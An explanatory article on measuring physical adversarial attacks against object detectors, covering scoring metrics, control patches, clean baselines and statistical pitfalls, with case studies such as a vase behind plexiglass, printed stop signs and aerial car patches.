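# Separating occlusion and false detections from adversarial effect in tests of physical attacks on object detectors

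## How detectors are scored and why an added object can lower the score

An object detector is a computer-vision model that locates objects in an image and names them. Driverless cars, robots and surveillance cameras use detectors to find people, vehicles and signs. In a physical adversarial attack, an attacker tries to make a detector fail by changing the scene in front of the camera. Attackers usually use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern optimised by computer to cause the failure. They can also use painted surfaces or solid objects, and the term "adversarial object" covers all three. Early examples reviewed in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) include an altered stop sign from 2018, a printable patch from 2019 that hides its wearer from a person detector, and a T-shirt from 2020.

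Researchers usually judge a physical attack by how far the detector's score falls after an object is added to the scene. But the score can fall for reasons unrelated to the object's printed pattern. A plain square of cardboard on someone's chest also hides part of the person, and the detector may have been missing that person before anyone added the cardboard. How much each cause matters depends partly on how the score is calculated.

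### Boxes, labels and matches

For each image, a detector returns a list of boxes. Each box has coordinates, a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1. To score the list, researchers need labels (often called the ground truth), which are boxes that annotators drew around the real objects.

A scoring program pairs boxes with labels by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they jointly cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Most commonly, a box matches a label if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. If several boxes qualify for the same labelled object, only the one with the highest overlap is matched and the others count as errors, as described in *TIDE*, a toolbox for diagnosing detector errors (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020). A matched box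 is a true positive. A box without a match is a false positive, or false box, and a labelled object without a match is a miss, or false negative. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found.

A box can be on a person and still fall below the 0.5 IoU cut-off. If the person's label is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector boxes only the head and chest, an area 100 wide and 90 tall, the IoU is 0.45. The program then records a miss and a false positive.

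In use, an operator sets a confidence threshold and ignores every box that scores below it. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for detectors that accept any class name. Precision and recall values apply only to the chosen threshold. Raising it removes false boxes but may also remove boxes around real objects.

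Average precision (AP) avoids fixing a single confidence threshold. The program pools all predicted boxes of one class from all images, sorts them by confidence, and works down the list, computing precision and recall after each box. It then interpolates by taking, at each level of recall, the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. AP is the area under the resulting curve and ranges from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100%). Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the APs over all classes. Because the procedure sorts boxes by confidence, it cannot be applied directly to models that return boxes without confidences.

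Many evaluations also average over IoU thresholds. The documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch gives the defaults of COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, as thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, with precision read at recall levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Mean average recall (mAR) is the detector's highest recall averaged over classes and, in COCO's version, over the IoU thresholds too. The choice of threshold can greatly change the score. In 2020, Bolya and colleagues scored the output of Mask R-CNN, then an established detector, and found an AP of 61.7% at an IoU of 0.5, 36.1% at 0.8 and 12.0% at 0.9.

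Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* that papers also define AP and mAP differently. In their survey, AP averages over classes at one IoU threshold, and mAP averages over thresholds.

### Ten objects

Suppose a set of images contains ten labelled cars, and a detector finds all ten and draws no other boxes. Precision is 1 at every step and AP is 1.0. Now someone adds an object to the scenes, and the detector draws ten false "car" boxes on it, all with higher confidence than the boxes on the real cars.

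The ten errors come before all ten real cars in the list, so precision is 1/11 after the first car, 2/12 after the second, and 10/20 after the tenth. That last value is the highest precision on the curve, so interpolation assigns 0.5 to every level of recall and AP is 0.5. (Without interpolation it would be about 0.33.) Recall is still 100% because the detector still finds every car.

If the same ten false boxes rank below the real cars, recall reaches 100% at perfect precision before the first false box is counted, so AP stays at 1.0. If the false boxes are labeled as another class, such as "boat", they do not enter the list for cars. They can lower the AP for boats, and therefore the mAP, if the evaluation scores boats.

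Suppose instead that the object covers three cars, and the detector misses them but produces no false boxes. Recall stops at 70% while precision stays at 1, so AP is 0.7.

| What the detector returns for ten labelled cars | AP | Recall | Missed cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cars found, no other boxes | 1.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Ten found, ten false "car" boxes ranked above them | 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| Ten found, ten false "car" boxes ranked below them | 1.0 | 100% | 0 |
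| Ten found, ten false boxes of another class | 1.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Seven found, three covered and missed, no false boxes | 0.7 | 70% | 3 |
| Seven found, three missed, ten false "car" boxes ranked above | 0.29 | 70% | 3 |

An attacker who wants to hide cars has failed in the second row, but the AP there is lower than in the fifth row, where the detector no longer reports three cars.

### Drop in mAP and attack success rate

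The other common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attack reaches its goal. Its value depends on what counts as a trial and as the goal. For attacks that hide objects, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, give a common form: one minus the ratio of true positives to labelled objects. By that definition, the ASR is 0% in the first four rows of the table and 30% in the last two.

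ASR can also rise without any drop in AP. Suppose an adversarial patch lowers the confidence of all ten correct boxes from 0.9 to 0.4 and the detector draws no other boxes. The ranking is unchanged, so AP is still 1.0 as long as the program keeps low-confidence boxes. But an operator who ignores boxes below 0.5 misses every car, so the ASR at that threshold is 100%.

Papers nevertheless use either mAP or success rate to measure an attack's strength. In their February 2026 review, Winter and colleagues found that some recent attacks were reported with mAP only, some with a success rate only, and some with both. The definition of "success" also varies, and they call it subjective. One paper counts an attack as successful when the detector gives the object the attacker's chosen label at an IoU above 0.3. Another counts a detection as correct only if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence is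 above a threshold that varies with the detector. They conclude that such rates cannot be compared directly between papers. The benchmark they then built leaves out patches because patches are visible by design and it is hard to measure their size, shape and realism on the same scale as faint changes to a whole image.

Cao and colleagues tabulated nine earlier patch methods, of which five reported mAP alone, three reported mAP and ASR, and one reported ASR alone. These counts are open to dispute, because Cao and colleagues list AdvART under mAP alone, while Winter and colleagues list it with a success rate as well. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that the lack of a common framework had also led to inconsistent assessments of existing patch defences.

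The measured drop also depends on the baseline. A fall in mAP from 50% to 40% is 10 percentage points, but it is 20% in the normalised form that Nguyen and colleagues use, which divides the drop by the clean score. According to Cao and colleagues, attack papers often take the detector's own output on the clean image as the ground truth. The clean score is then perfect by construction, so the measured drop excludes the detector's existing mistakes but still includes any effect the patch has merely by covering part of the scene.

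A low score is therefore hard to interpret on its own. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that a patch optimised against YOLOv9, a fast detector, lowered its mAP to 6.95% on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs. A score that low means the output was badly wrong, but it does not show how many pedestrians had no box near them. In examples from Cao and colleagues, mAP drops to nearly zero even though no person goes completely undetected. In some, the detector replaces one good box with several overlapping fragments, none with an IoU above 0.5. In others, it draws a single box around part of the body. In both cases, each person counts as a miss and each of these boxes as a false positive.

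Cao and colleagues argue that a car would brake for such a box anyway. They propose a stricter rate that counts a person as lost only if no predicted box touches the person's label. Liang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that a misplaced box is worse than a missing one. The downstream system can at least detect that a box is missing, whereas a confident box in the wrong place looks just like a correct one. Which view is right depends on what that system does with the box. Braking for anything in the road needs only a rough position, while a robot that reaches for an object needs accurate coordinates. The stricter rate also has a flaw in tests of worn patches. It counts a person as detected even if the only "person" box is drawn tightly around the patch on their chest, because that box touches the label.

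### Where a drop can come from

The simplest explanation for a miss is that the detector would have missed the object anyway. Liang and colleagues tested eleven models on 999 street images from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded from a moving vehicle, with one pedestrian in each. Without a patch, the models located the pedestrian in between 27.6% and 90.7% of cases. If every miss counted as a success, a patch with no effect would therefore score over 72% against the weakest model. Difficult camera angles also cause misses that are not due to the patch. *AdvScene* (2026), which tests patches across many views of a scene, therefore reports the additional failure caused by the patch, called "attack gain", alongside the raw attack success rate (ASR).

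An object that occludes part of a person removes evidence the detector would have used, whatever the object's surface looks like. It can also shift the edges of the predicted box enough to drop the IoU below 0.5. Liang and colleagues note that a grey patch can cause a miss in this way, and that a plain ASR may therefore overstate the adversarial effect.

A detector may also draw a box on the added object itself, for example by mistaking a printed square for a sign, a screen or a person. As in the ten-car example, such a false detection lowers AP only if it is in the class being scored and ranks high enough. Liang and colleagues ask their vision-language models (language models that also take images) for exactly one box per image. In that case, a box on the patch replaces the box on the person, so the false detection and the miss are the same error.

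An added object may also lower the score simply because it is unfamiliar, and this effect is harder to isolate. Detectors learn from photographs in which people seldom carry large, flat, high-contrast squares, so any strange object might disturb the output somewhat, even if it hides little and nobody designed it as an attack. A square of random noise is strange in this sense, and a blank square is too, though less so.

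The remaining effect is the one the attacker intended, and it depends on the optimised pattern. It may be suppression (the loss of a correct detection of a real object), false boxes, or both.

### Comparisons that separate the sources

The clean baseline is the detector's result on the same or a matched scene with nothing added, and it measures the errors that were already present. To separate occlusion from adversarial effect, a tester also needs a control patch, which is an unoptimised patch of grey, white or random noise with the same size, shape and position as the adversarial patch.

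Comparing the clean baseline with the control patch gives the effect of placing any such object there. That effect combines occlusion, the object's strangeness and any boxes that the detector draws on the plain square. Using two different controls can partly separate these causes. A grey square and a noise square cover the same area, so if the detector does worse with the noise, the extra loss must come from the look of the surface. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) uses such a pair, a blank black screen and a random-noise patch, to find how much its own patches add. It also criticizes many physical tests for only showing examples, or for giving an ASR over video frames that does not allow a fair comparison of patches.

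Comparing the control patch with the adversarial patch holds the covered area constant, so any remaining difference comes from the printed pattern. How much of that difference is due to the optimisation depends on the control. With a plain grey control, the difference includes the effect any busy texture would have, and using noise of similar contrast instead removes some of that effect. The comparison also assumes that nothing else has changed, which is easy to guarantee when a program pastes both patches into the same photograph but much harder with two photographs taken minutes apart.

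Neither comparison shows what kind of error has increased, so the tester also has to count missed objects and false boxes separately. Liang and colleagues sort failures by whether the model returned no box, a box on the patch, or a box on neither the patch nor the person. Bolya and colleagues use six types: wrong class, poor position, both at once, duplicate box, box on background, and missed object. Winter and colleagues use two measures to distinguish failures to find an object from failures to classify it. The first is AP with all classes merged into one, so that a misclassified object still counts as found. The second is the share of labelled objects found with the right class. On YOLOv3, an older detector, an attack that faintly altered the whole image to change the predicted labels lowered the first measure by 19.5% and the second by 51.0%.

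### Why the differences need not add up

The gap between the clean and control scores and the gap between the control and adversarial scores add up to the total drop, but they do not necessarily show how much each cause lowered the score.

If a grey patch alone causes misses in 60 images out of 100, an adversarial patch can add at most 40, even if the detector misses the object every time. Liang and colleagues point out that subtracting the grey patch's miss rate may therefore understate the adversarial effect, so they count failures only on images that the model still gets right under the grey patch. Subtraction also hides how many results changed, because new misses and recoveries cancel out. Suppose that, out of 100 images, the detector misses the person in images 1 to 20 under the grey patch and in images 11 to 40 under the adversarial one. The miss rate rises by 10 points, from 20% to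 30%, but there are 20 new misses and 10 recoveries.

AP makes false boxes and misses harder to separate because their effects multiply. In the last row of the ten-car table, which has both, recall stops at 70% with a precision of 7/17, so AP is 0.7 × 7/17, or 0.29. Deleting the false boxes would raise AP to 0.7, a gain of 0.41. Removing the three missed cars from the labels, which is how Bolya and colleagues simulate fixing misses, would instead raise AP from 0.29 to 0.41, a gain of 0.12. Adding both gains to the starting score gives 0.82, but making both repairs together raises AP to 1.0.

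Real detectors behave the same way. Bolya and colleagues started from an AP of 58.1 for Mask R-CNN and found that removing all false positives raised it by 15.9, while repairing all misses raised it by 17.8. Adding both gains to the starting score gives 91.8, where one might expect 100. Making the repairs one after another does bring the total to 100, but the gain from each repair then depends on the order. In the ten-car case, deleting the false boxes raises the score by 0.41 if it comes first and 0.59 if it comes last. Bolya and colleagues therefore measure each repair from the unrepaired score and accept that the gains add up to less than the full improvement.

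Counting errors directly avoids this algebra, but misses and false boxes are counted in different units. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026), which applies the six error types from *TIDE*, counts misses in labelled objects and all other errors in predicted boxes. Three misses among ten cars make a miss rate of 30%, but ten false boxes have no comparable total to divide by, because a detector can draw as many boxes on a patch as its settings allow.

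## A vase behind a plexiglass sheet: testing with no patch and with a white patch

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020; first version 2019) ran an early test that included both a clean baseline and a control patch. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, they placed a single green vase behind a sheet of plexiglass and put square patches on the sheet, in view of a mounted camera. They objected that papers mostly reported physical attacks as a count of successes across varying scenes, even though small changes to a scene can greatly alter the result. Their setup kept the scene fixed so that they could change one thing at a time.

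Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero used YOLOv2, a detector from 2016 that has "vase" among its classes. They tested each patch at five distances (the shortest was 1 inch), under two bulbs (LED and halogen) and in two positions (centre and right). Each of these 20 conditions had 500 video frames, for a total of 10,000 frames per patch.

The test compared three adversarial patches with a square of white paper and with no patch. Two of the patches were designed to lower the product of YOLOv2's class score and its objectness score, which estimates how likely a box is to contain any object. One of these was made using photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and the other, the "composite" patch, was made using ImageNet and a second collection. The third patch was made using ImageNet and was designed to lower only the objectness score.

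### Misses with nothing added

With no patch and the vase at 1 inch, YOLOv2 found the vase in 0 of 500 frames under the LED bulb and 182 of 500 under the halogen bulb. With the white square at the centre of the sheet, it found the vase in all 500 frames under each bulb.

Anyone who had filmed only an adversarial patch at that distance under the LED bulb, and got no detections, would have recorded a 100% success rate even though the patch had not caused the missed detections. A tester who had filmed only the white square and the adversarial patch would have made the reverse mistake of assuming that the vase was easy to find there.

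The 500 new detections with white paper are harder to explain, because occlusion cannot account for them. The paper may have changed the camera's exposure or focus, which Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero list among the difficulties of real-world tests. YOLOv2 may also have drawn its "vase" box around the paper, which a count of detections would not reveal.

The baseline also varied with distance. YOLOv2 detected the vase less often from further away, though its confidence stayed fairly high when it did. The trend was similar for all the patches, and at 15 inches Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero could not tell whether a patch or the detector's own weakness had caused the drop. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, detection scores for life-sized figures with no patch also generally fell as the camera moved from 2 to 9 metres away.

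### The score

To combine the conditions, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero defined a score S(P,E) for a patch P over a set of conditions E:

S(P,E) = mean over all conditions in E of (detections with no patch − detections with patch P) ÷ frames

A condition contributes 1 if the detector found the vase once in every frame without the patch and never with it. It contributes 0 if the patch changed nothing and a negative number if the patch added detections. The highest possible score is therefore the average detection rate with no patch, which Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero put at about 0.7 for the halogen conditions.

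| Patch | S(P,E) | Minus the white-paper score |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, class × objectness | 0.536 | 0.295 |
| ImageNet, class × objectness | 0.424 | 0.183 |
| White paper | 0.241 | 0 |
| ImageNet, objectness only | 0.135 | −0.106 |

Blank white paper scored 45% as much as the best adversarial patch and nearly twice as much as the worst. The worst patch scored lower than the paper under both bulbs, so the result does not come from one kind of lighting. All three adversarial patches seem to work when compared with the clean baseline alone, but only two do when compared with white paper.

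Both scores use the same no-patch counts, so subtracting the white-paper score from the adversarial-patch score cancels those counts. The last column of the table is therefore the average of (detections with white paper − detections with the adversarial patch) ÷ frames, which does not depend on the clean baseline. For the composite patch, the printed pattern removed 0.295 more detections per frame than white paper did.

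The −0.106 is more ambiguous. The objectness-only pattern may have had little effect, or white paper may be an unusually disruptive control because it is so bright. One control is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and later experiments also used grey and noise patches.

White paper's average score also combines large effects in opposite directions, which partly cancel. With the paper at the centre at 1 inch, the score was −1 under LED light and (182 − 500) ÷ 500, or −0.636, under halogen, so the paper increased detections in both conditions. Across the other 18 conditions, the score averaged about 0.36, which means the paper reduced detections by more than a third of a detection per frame on average.

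### 955 detections of one vase

The formula counts detections, and a detector can output two boxes for the same vase in one frame. In one condition with the ImageNet class × objectness patch, YOLOv2 produced 955 "vase" detections in 500 frames. The scene contained one vase, so at least 455 of those were duplicates or false detections.

The formula still lowers the patch's score for each extra box. If the baseline in that condition had been 500, the patch would have scored (500 − 955) ÷ 500 = −0.91 there, even though a patch that completely failed to hide the vase should score 0. Capping the count at 500 would remove that −0.91. Averaged over 20 conditions, this would raise the patch's overall score by 0.0455, from 0.424 to about 0.469. The ranking would stay the same, but the gap to the composite patch would shrink from 0.112 to about 0.067.

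Even the capped figure may be too low. If YOLOv2 drew three boxes in some frames and none in others, it found the vase in fewer than 500 frames. Capping also doesn't remove duplicates in conditions with lower totals, since 400 detections could come from 400 frames with one box each or 200 frames with two. It would be better to count each frame at most once, using the usual IoU match. The IoU match would also have revealed any boxes around the patch.

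### Gaps in the baseline

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero recorded the no-patch condition only with the vase at the centre, so the ten conditions at the right-hand position had no matching baseline. If the change of position alone made the vase harder to detect, the score includes that loss in the patch's effect. The comparison with white paper avoids this problem because they recorded the paper in both positions.

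A low score is also ambiguous, as the paper acknowledges. A detector scores 0 if it finds the vase in all 500 frames both with and without the patch, but also if it never finds the vase at all. The first result is evidence that the patch failed, but the second isn't evidence either way, because there were no detections for the patch to remove. Printing the baseline count beside each difference would distinguish the two cases, though the result would no longer be a single number, which was the paper's aim.

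Dividing by the baseline does not help here. At 1 inch, the baseline under LED light is zero, and under halogen light the white square would have a relative detection rate of 500 ÷ 182, or 275%.

### Stop signs in 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) had used a ratio of this kind two years earlier in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, which tested whether altered stop signs still fooled a detector after printing. They photographed real stop signs from a car and ran an early YOLO detector on 100 of the photographs. They cropped out each sign and altered its pixels by three methods: a single step (fast sign), repeated small steps (iterative) and a numerical search (L-BFGS). They then printed the unaltered and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

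They reported the detection rate on the original full photographs and the physical rate on photographs of the prints. They also reported a relative rate, which is the physical rate for altered signs divided by the rate for unaltered prints at the same distance.

| Sign | Original rate | Physical, 0.5 m | Relative, 0.5 m | Physical, 1.5 m | Relative, 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 30% | 65% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
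| Fast sign | 8% | 57% | 88% | 29% | 104% |
| Iterative | 0% | 29% | 45% | 27% | 96% |
| L-BFGS | 6% | 34% | 52% | 33% | 118% |

The alteration reduced detection much more at 0.5 metres than at 1.5 metres. From 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of the iterative signs, a drop of more than half. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of the iterative signs, so the alteration made almost no difference. Without the results for the unaltered prints, the attack would have looked equally strong at both distances.

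An unaltered print controls well for occlusion, because the altered sign covers nothing that the unaltered one leaves visible, but it does not control for texture. Lu and colleagues used large pixel changes and did not print signs with random noise of the same strength, so some of the loss at 0.5 metres could be an effect that any noisy surface would have.

The relative rate is a net figure, so signs that the detector found only when altered cancel out signs that it missed only when altered. Lu and colleagues also give a "destruction rate", the share of altered images that stop fooling the detector once printed and photographed. For the iterative signs, it was 32% at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres. These percentages are consistent with the detector finding altered prints of 21 of the 65 signs it had found unaltered at 0.5 metres, and 24 of the 28 at 1.5 metres. If those counts are right,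 the alteration hid 44 signs at 0.5 metres, while the detector found 8 altered signs that it had missed unaltered. At 1.5 metres, the alteration hid 4 signs and the detector found 3 that it had missed unaltered.

These counts are better evidence than the relative rate that distance weakened the alteration, because they leave out signs the detector missed anyway. But the 28 signs it could still find from further away were probably the clearest, and clear signs may also be harder to disguise.

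Lu and colleagues concluded that such attacks might pose little danger to driverless cars. This was soon contradicted as a general claim. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) optimised their alterations for varying physical conditions, and YOLOv2 missed one altered stop sign and reported another as an umbrella. The comparison with unaltered prints is still a sound method.

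### Many frames of one scene

Lu and colleagues also advised taking several images in the same setting to tell natural errors from adversarial ones, because detector errors are "quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent". In their road test, the detector called an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They attributed this mainly to low resolution and natural error.

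Detectors do flicker like this. *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018) compared YOLO's output with human counts on images taken one second apart by fixed street cameras. While one person remained in view at a café, YOLO detected zero, one and two people at different moments. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) found that detectors' output changed noticeably between consecutive frames of largely static scenes, and that it varied more in lighter models such as YOLOv5 than in heavier ones. A single photograph is therefore weak evidence, and it is sensible to average over many frames.

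Lu and colleagues' rule does not hold in general, however. With no patch present, YOLOv2 missed the vase in all 500 frames under LED light. Natural errors can be perfectly consistent, so consistency is not a sign of an attack. A test without the patch is needed to identify such a miss as natural.

The 500 frames are not 500 independent trials, because consecutive frames share the vase, the light, the camera angle and the exact placement of the patch. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, uses the term pseudoreplication for treating dependent observations, including measurements correlated in time, as independent. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* distinguishes the experimental unit, the smallest entity to which a researcher can independently assign a treatment, from the observational unit, on which measurements are made.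 In the vase test, the researchers assigned a patch to a scene and then measured frames, so each setup is one experimental unit, however long the recording.

The 182 detections in 500 frames give a rate of 36.4%, and the usual formula for independent trials gives a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 41%. At best, that interval applies to more frames of the same setup. If someone moved the vase and put it back, the rate could fall well outside it.

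Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give an approximation for the effective number of independent observations:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of observations, m is the average number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between observations within a group. In the vase test, each patch had N = 10,000 frames, from 20 conditions of m = 500 frames each. These frames would be equivalent to about 196 independent observations if ρ were 0.1, and about 33 if it were 0.6, the value Baygin and colleagues use in their example. If all frames in a condition gave the same result, they would be equivalent to 20, one per condition. Nobody has published ρ for these recordings, but counts of 0 and 500 out of 500 suggest it was high in at least some conditions.

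Language-model testing has the same problem when several questions share a passage. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated a standard error of 1.34 points for one reading-comprehension test after allowing for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, because this cancels much of the variation in difficulty. The equivalent for patches is to compare white paper with the adversarial pattern within each condition and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of those 20 differences.

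When Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero compared the two positions, they reported 68% intervals, which are much narrower than the customary 95% intervals. Only the two class × objectness patches had intervals that excluded zero at both positions. In their analysis of variance, none of the scores differed significantly from zero (p = 0.323 for the composite patch, 0.219 and 0.969 for the two ImageNet patches, and 0.595 for white paper). The analysis presumably used averages over conditions, because a score of 0.536 would have been dozens of standard errors from zero if the 10,000 frames per patch had been treated as independent. The order of the four patches is therefore tentative. All 20 conditions also used the same vase, so even a significant result would not have shown that the patches work on other vases.

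In a later physical test, Zheng and colleagues captured 540 frames, slightly more than the vase test used for a single condition, but divided them among 30 patches and varied the distance, angle and light. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts drives instead of frames. Its testers drove each production car past an altered sign ten times, moving the car away and clearing the recognition system's memory between runs, and reported an overall success rate of 97%. Each run was a new approach to the sign, but the whole test took place on one sunny afternoon.

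The vase test could have included repeats of this kind with the same 500 frames per condition, split into ten recordings of 50. Removing and replacing the vase and the patch between recordings would have shown how much the count changes from one setup to the next.

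## Aerial footage, cardboard figures and simulated streets: obtaining comparable scenes

The quality of a clean baseline depends on how closely the scene filmed without the patch matches the scene filmed with it. The match is close for a vase on a fixed rig, but outdoors the sun moves, a drone drifts and a car is hard to park in exactly the same spot twice. In *PADetBench*, a benchmark of physical attacks, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) show comparison photographs that differ in camera angle and shadow, and note that either difference can fool a neural network without any patch.

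Suppose a detector finds an unpatched car in 90% of frames in the shade and 75% in the sun. If the tester films the unpatched car in the shade and the patched car in the sun, and the detector finds the patched car in 60% of frames, the patch appears to lower the detection rate by 30 percentage points, but 15 of those are due to the sun. Averaging over more frames would not remove this error, because every patched frame was filmed in the sun.

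Some researchers accept that the frames will not match and compare averages, some replace the person with a cardboard figure that stays still, and some render the whole scene by computer.

### Cars filmed from above

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, trained YOLOv3 to find cars from overhead. They then filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They laid a printed A0 sheet on the roof of some cars. They put three paper strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, on the ground around others, so that the strips covered no part of the car.

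They tracked each car through a recording with the patch and a separate recording without it, and noted the detector's objectness score for that car in every frame. As the frames did not correspond, they compared the two recordings as wholes, using two ratios:

Objectness score ratio (OSR) = mean score with the patch ÷ mean score without it

Normalised detection rate (NDR) = share of frames scoring at least τ with the patch ÷ share of frames scoring at least τ without it

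Here τ is the threshold above which a car counts as detected. Both ratios are 1 if the patch changes nothing, and lower values mean a stronger effect.

Suppose a car scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 in five frames without a patch, and 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in four frames with one. The means are 0.8 and 0.4, so the OSR is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds the car in every clean frame and half the patched ones, so the NDR is also 0.5. At 0.7, it finds the car in 80% of the clean frames and none of the patched ones, so the NDR is 0. If all four patched frames had scored 0.4, the OSR would still be 0.5, but the NDR at a threshold of 0.5 would be 0. An operator therefore cannot tell from the OSR how many detections the patch removed.

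The NDR, like the relative rate in the 2017 stop-sign test, needs to be reported with the clean rate, because a fall from 100% to 50% and a fall from 20% to 10% both give 0.5.

Du and colleagues plotted the NDR for the roof patches against the threshold, and tabulated the OSR for each car and setting:

| Scene | Car | Patch | Conditions | Mean OSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | Grey | Roof | Moving, sun and shade | 0.343 |
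| Side street | Grey | Roof | Static, sun | 0.251 |
| Side street | Grey | Roof | Static, shade | 0.255 |
| Side street | Grey | Around car | Static, sun | 0.429 |
| Side street | White | Roof | Moving, sun and shade | 0.286 |
| Side street | White | Roof | Static, sun | 0.285 |
| Side street | White | Roof | Static, shade | 0.197 |
| Side street | White | Around car | Static, sun | 0.748 |
| Car park | Grey | Roof | Static, sun | 0.509 |
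| Car park | Blue | Roof | Static, shade | 0.208 |
| Car park | White | Roof | Static, sun | 0.746 |

These ratios correspond to reductions of 25% to 80% (the paper's text gives the upper end as 85%, but a ratio of 0.197 is an 80% reduction). Results differed widely between settings. For the stationary white car with a roof patch in the sun, the OSR was 0.285 in the side street and 0.746 in the car park. Du and colleagues used a different camera and camera height in each setting and optimised a separate pattern for each, so the table cannot show which of these caused the difference.

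The average drops in score are also smaller than those in the paper's example pictures. In one picture, the score of a car in the side street fell from 0.914 to 0.288 with strips around it, a ratio of 0.32. The mean ratios for the strips were 0.429 and 0.748.

The clean footage is the weakest part of the comparison. In the car park, the two recordings were about equally long (1,084 frames with the patches and 1,042 without), but the side street had 4,699 frames with the patches and only 526 without. At 25 frames a second, those 526 frames last 21 seconds, and they were the baseline for all eight side-street results, which cover sun, shade, parked cars and moving cars. If the cars were unusually easy to detect in those 21 seconds, every ratio in that scene would be too low.

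Such a mismatch probably could not cause a fall of 75% or 80%, but it might cause a fall of 25%. To check, testers could film the clean scene twice and divide one mean score by the other. The result should be close to 1, and its distance from 1 would indicate how much the ratio can vary without a patch.

Du and colleagues didn't print a control patch either. They tested random patterns only by pasting them into photographs, where the same image can serve as its own baseline, and averaged the relative loss of objectness over all the cars. In the side street, a random roof pattern lowered objectness by 29% and the best optimised one by 71%. In the car park the figures were 51% and 88%. The white car's 25% loss under a printed patch in the car park is therefore smaller than the 51% average for random patterns pasted into images of the same scene. Pasted and printed patches aren't directly comparable,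 but the result gives little reason to credit the optimisation.

Random strips around the car lowered objectness by 22% without covering any of it. Occlusion cannot explain that loss, so part of the effect must come from putting an unfamiliar pattern next to the car.

### The same ratio in 2026

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used the OSR for the same reason. They argue that perfectly paired images are difficult to obtain from the air because viewpoint, light, vehicle position and camera motion all change slightly, so a frame-by-frame reduction would be unreliable. They credit their table of physical results to Du and colleagues, and its ratios and frame totals match the earlier ones, so it is not a replication.

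The paper does add a digital test that reports mAP as well as objectness. The detector's clean score on the side-street images was 56.2%.

| Patch position | mAP, random pattern | mAP, optimised pattern | Random pattern's drop as a share of the optimised pattern's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 72% |
| Around three sides | 27.3% | 7.5% | 59% |
| Along two sides | 39.7% | 10.9% | 37% |

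Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns, rather than occlusion or placement, mainly caused the fall in performance. Their mAP figures do not support this for the roof patch, since a random pattern in the same position produced almost three quarters of the fall. That share is high partly because the random pattern left only 20 points of mAP for an optimised pattern to remove.

Their objectness figures support the conclusion better. The random roof pattern lowered objectness by 29% and the optimised one by 73%, so the random pattern had only 40% of the optimised pattern's effect by this measure. The two measures can differ because the objectness figure follows one box per car, whereas mAP also reflects shifted and false boxes. Which optimised patterns are best also depends on the measure. Patterns trained with simulated weather lowered mAP further in all three positions, but patterns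 trained without it lowered objectness further. Woo and Lee rely on the objectness figures when they say that training with simulated weather does not help.

### A screen and six cardboard figures

Indoors, a tester can keep nearly everything constant. The November 2025 study *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting, and displayed the patches on a digital screen instead of printing them. The researchers could change the pattern without touching the screen, so every pattern had exactly the same size, position and angle. This setup removes the small errors that come from reprinting and reattaching a patch and from asking a person to repeat a pose.

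They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. For each pattern, they averaged the detector's highest score from each frame. The baselines were a black screen and a screen showing random noise.

Both baselines have the screen in place, so they are control patches and can't be used to measure how much the screen itself lowers the score. To measure that, the researchers would need to film the figure without the screen, which should be easy because the figure never moves.

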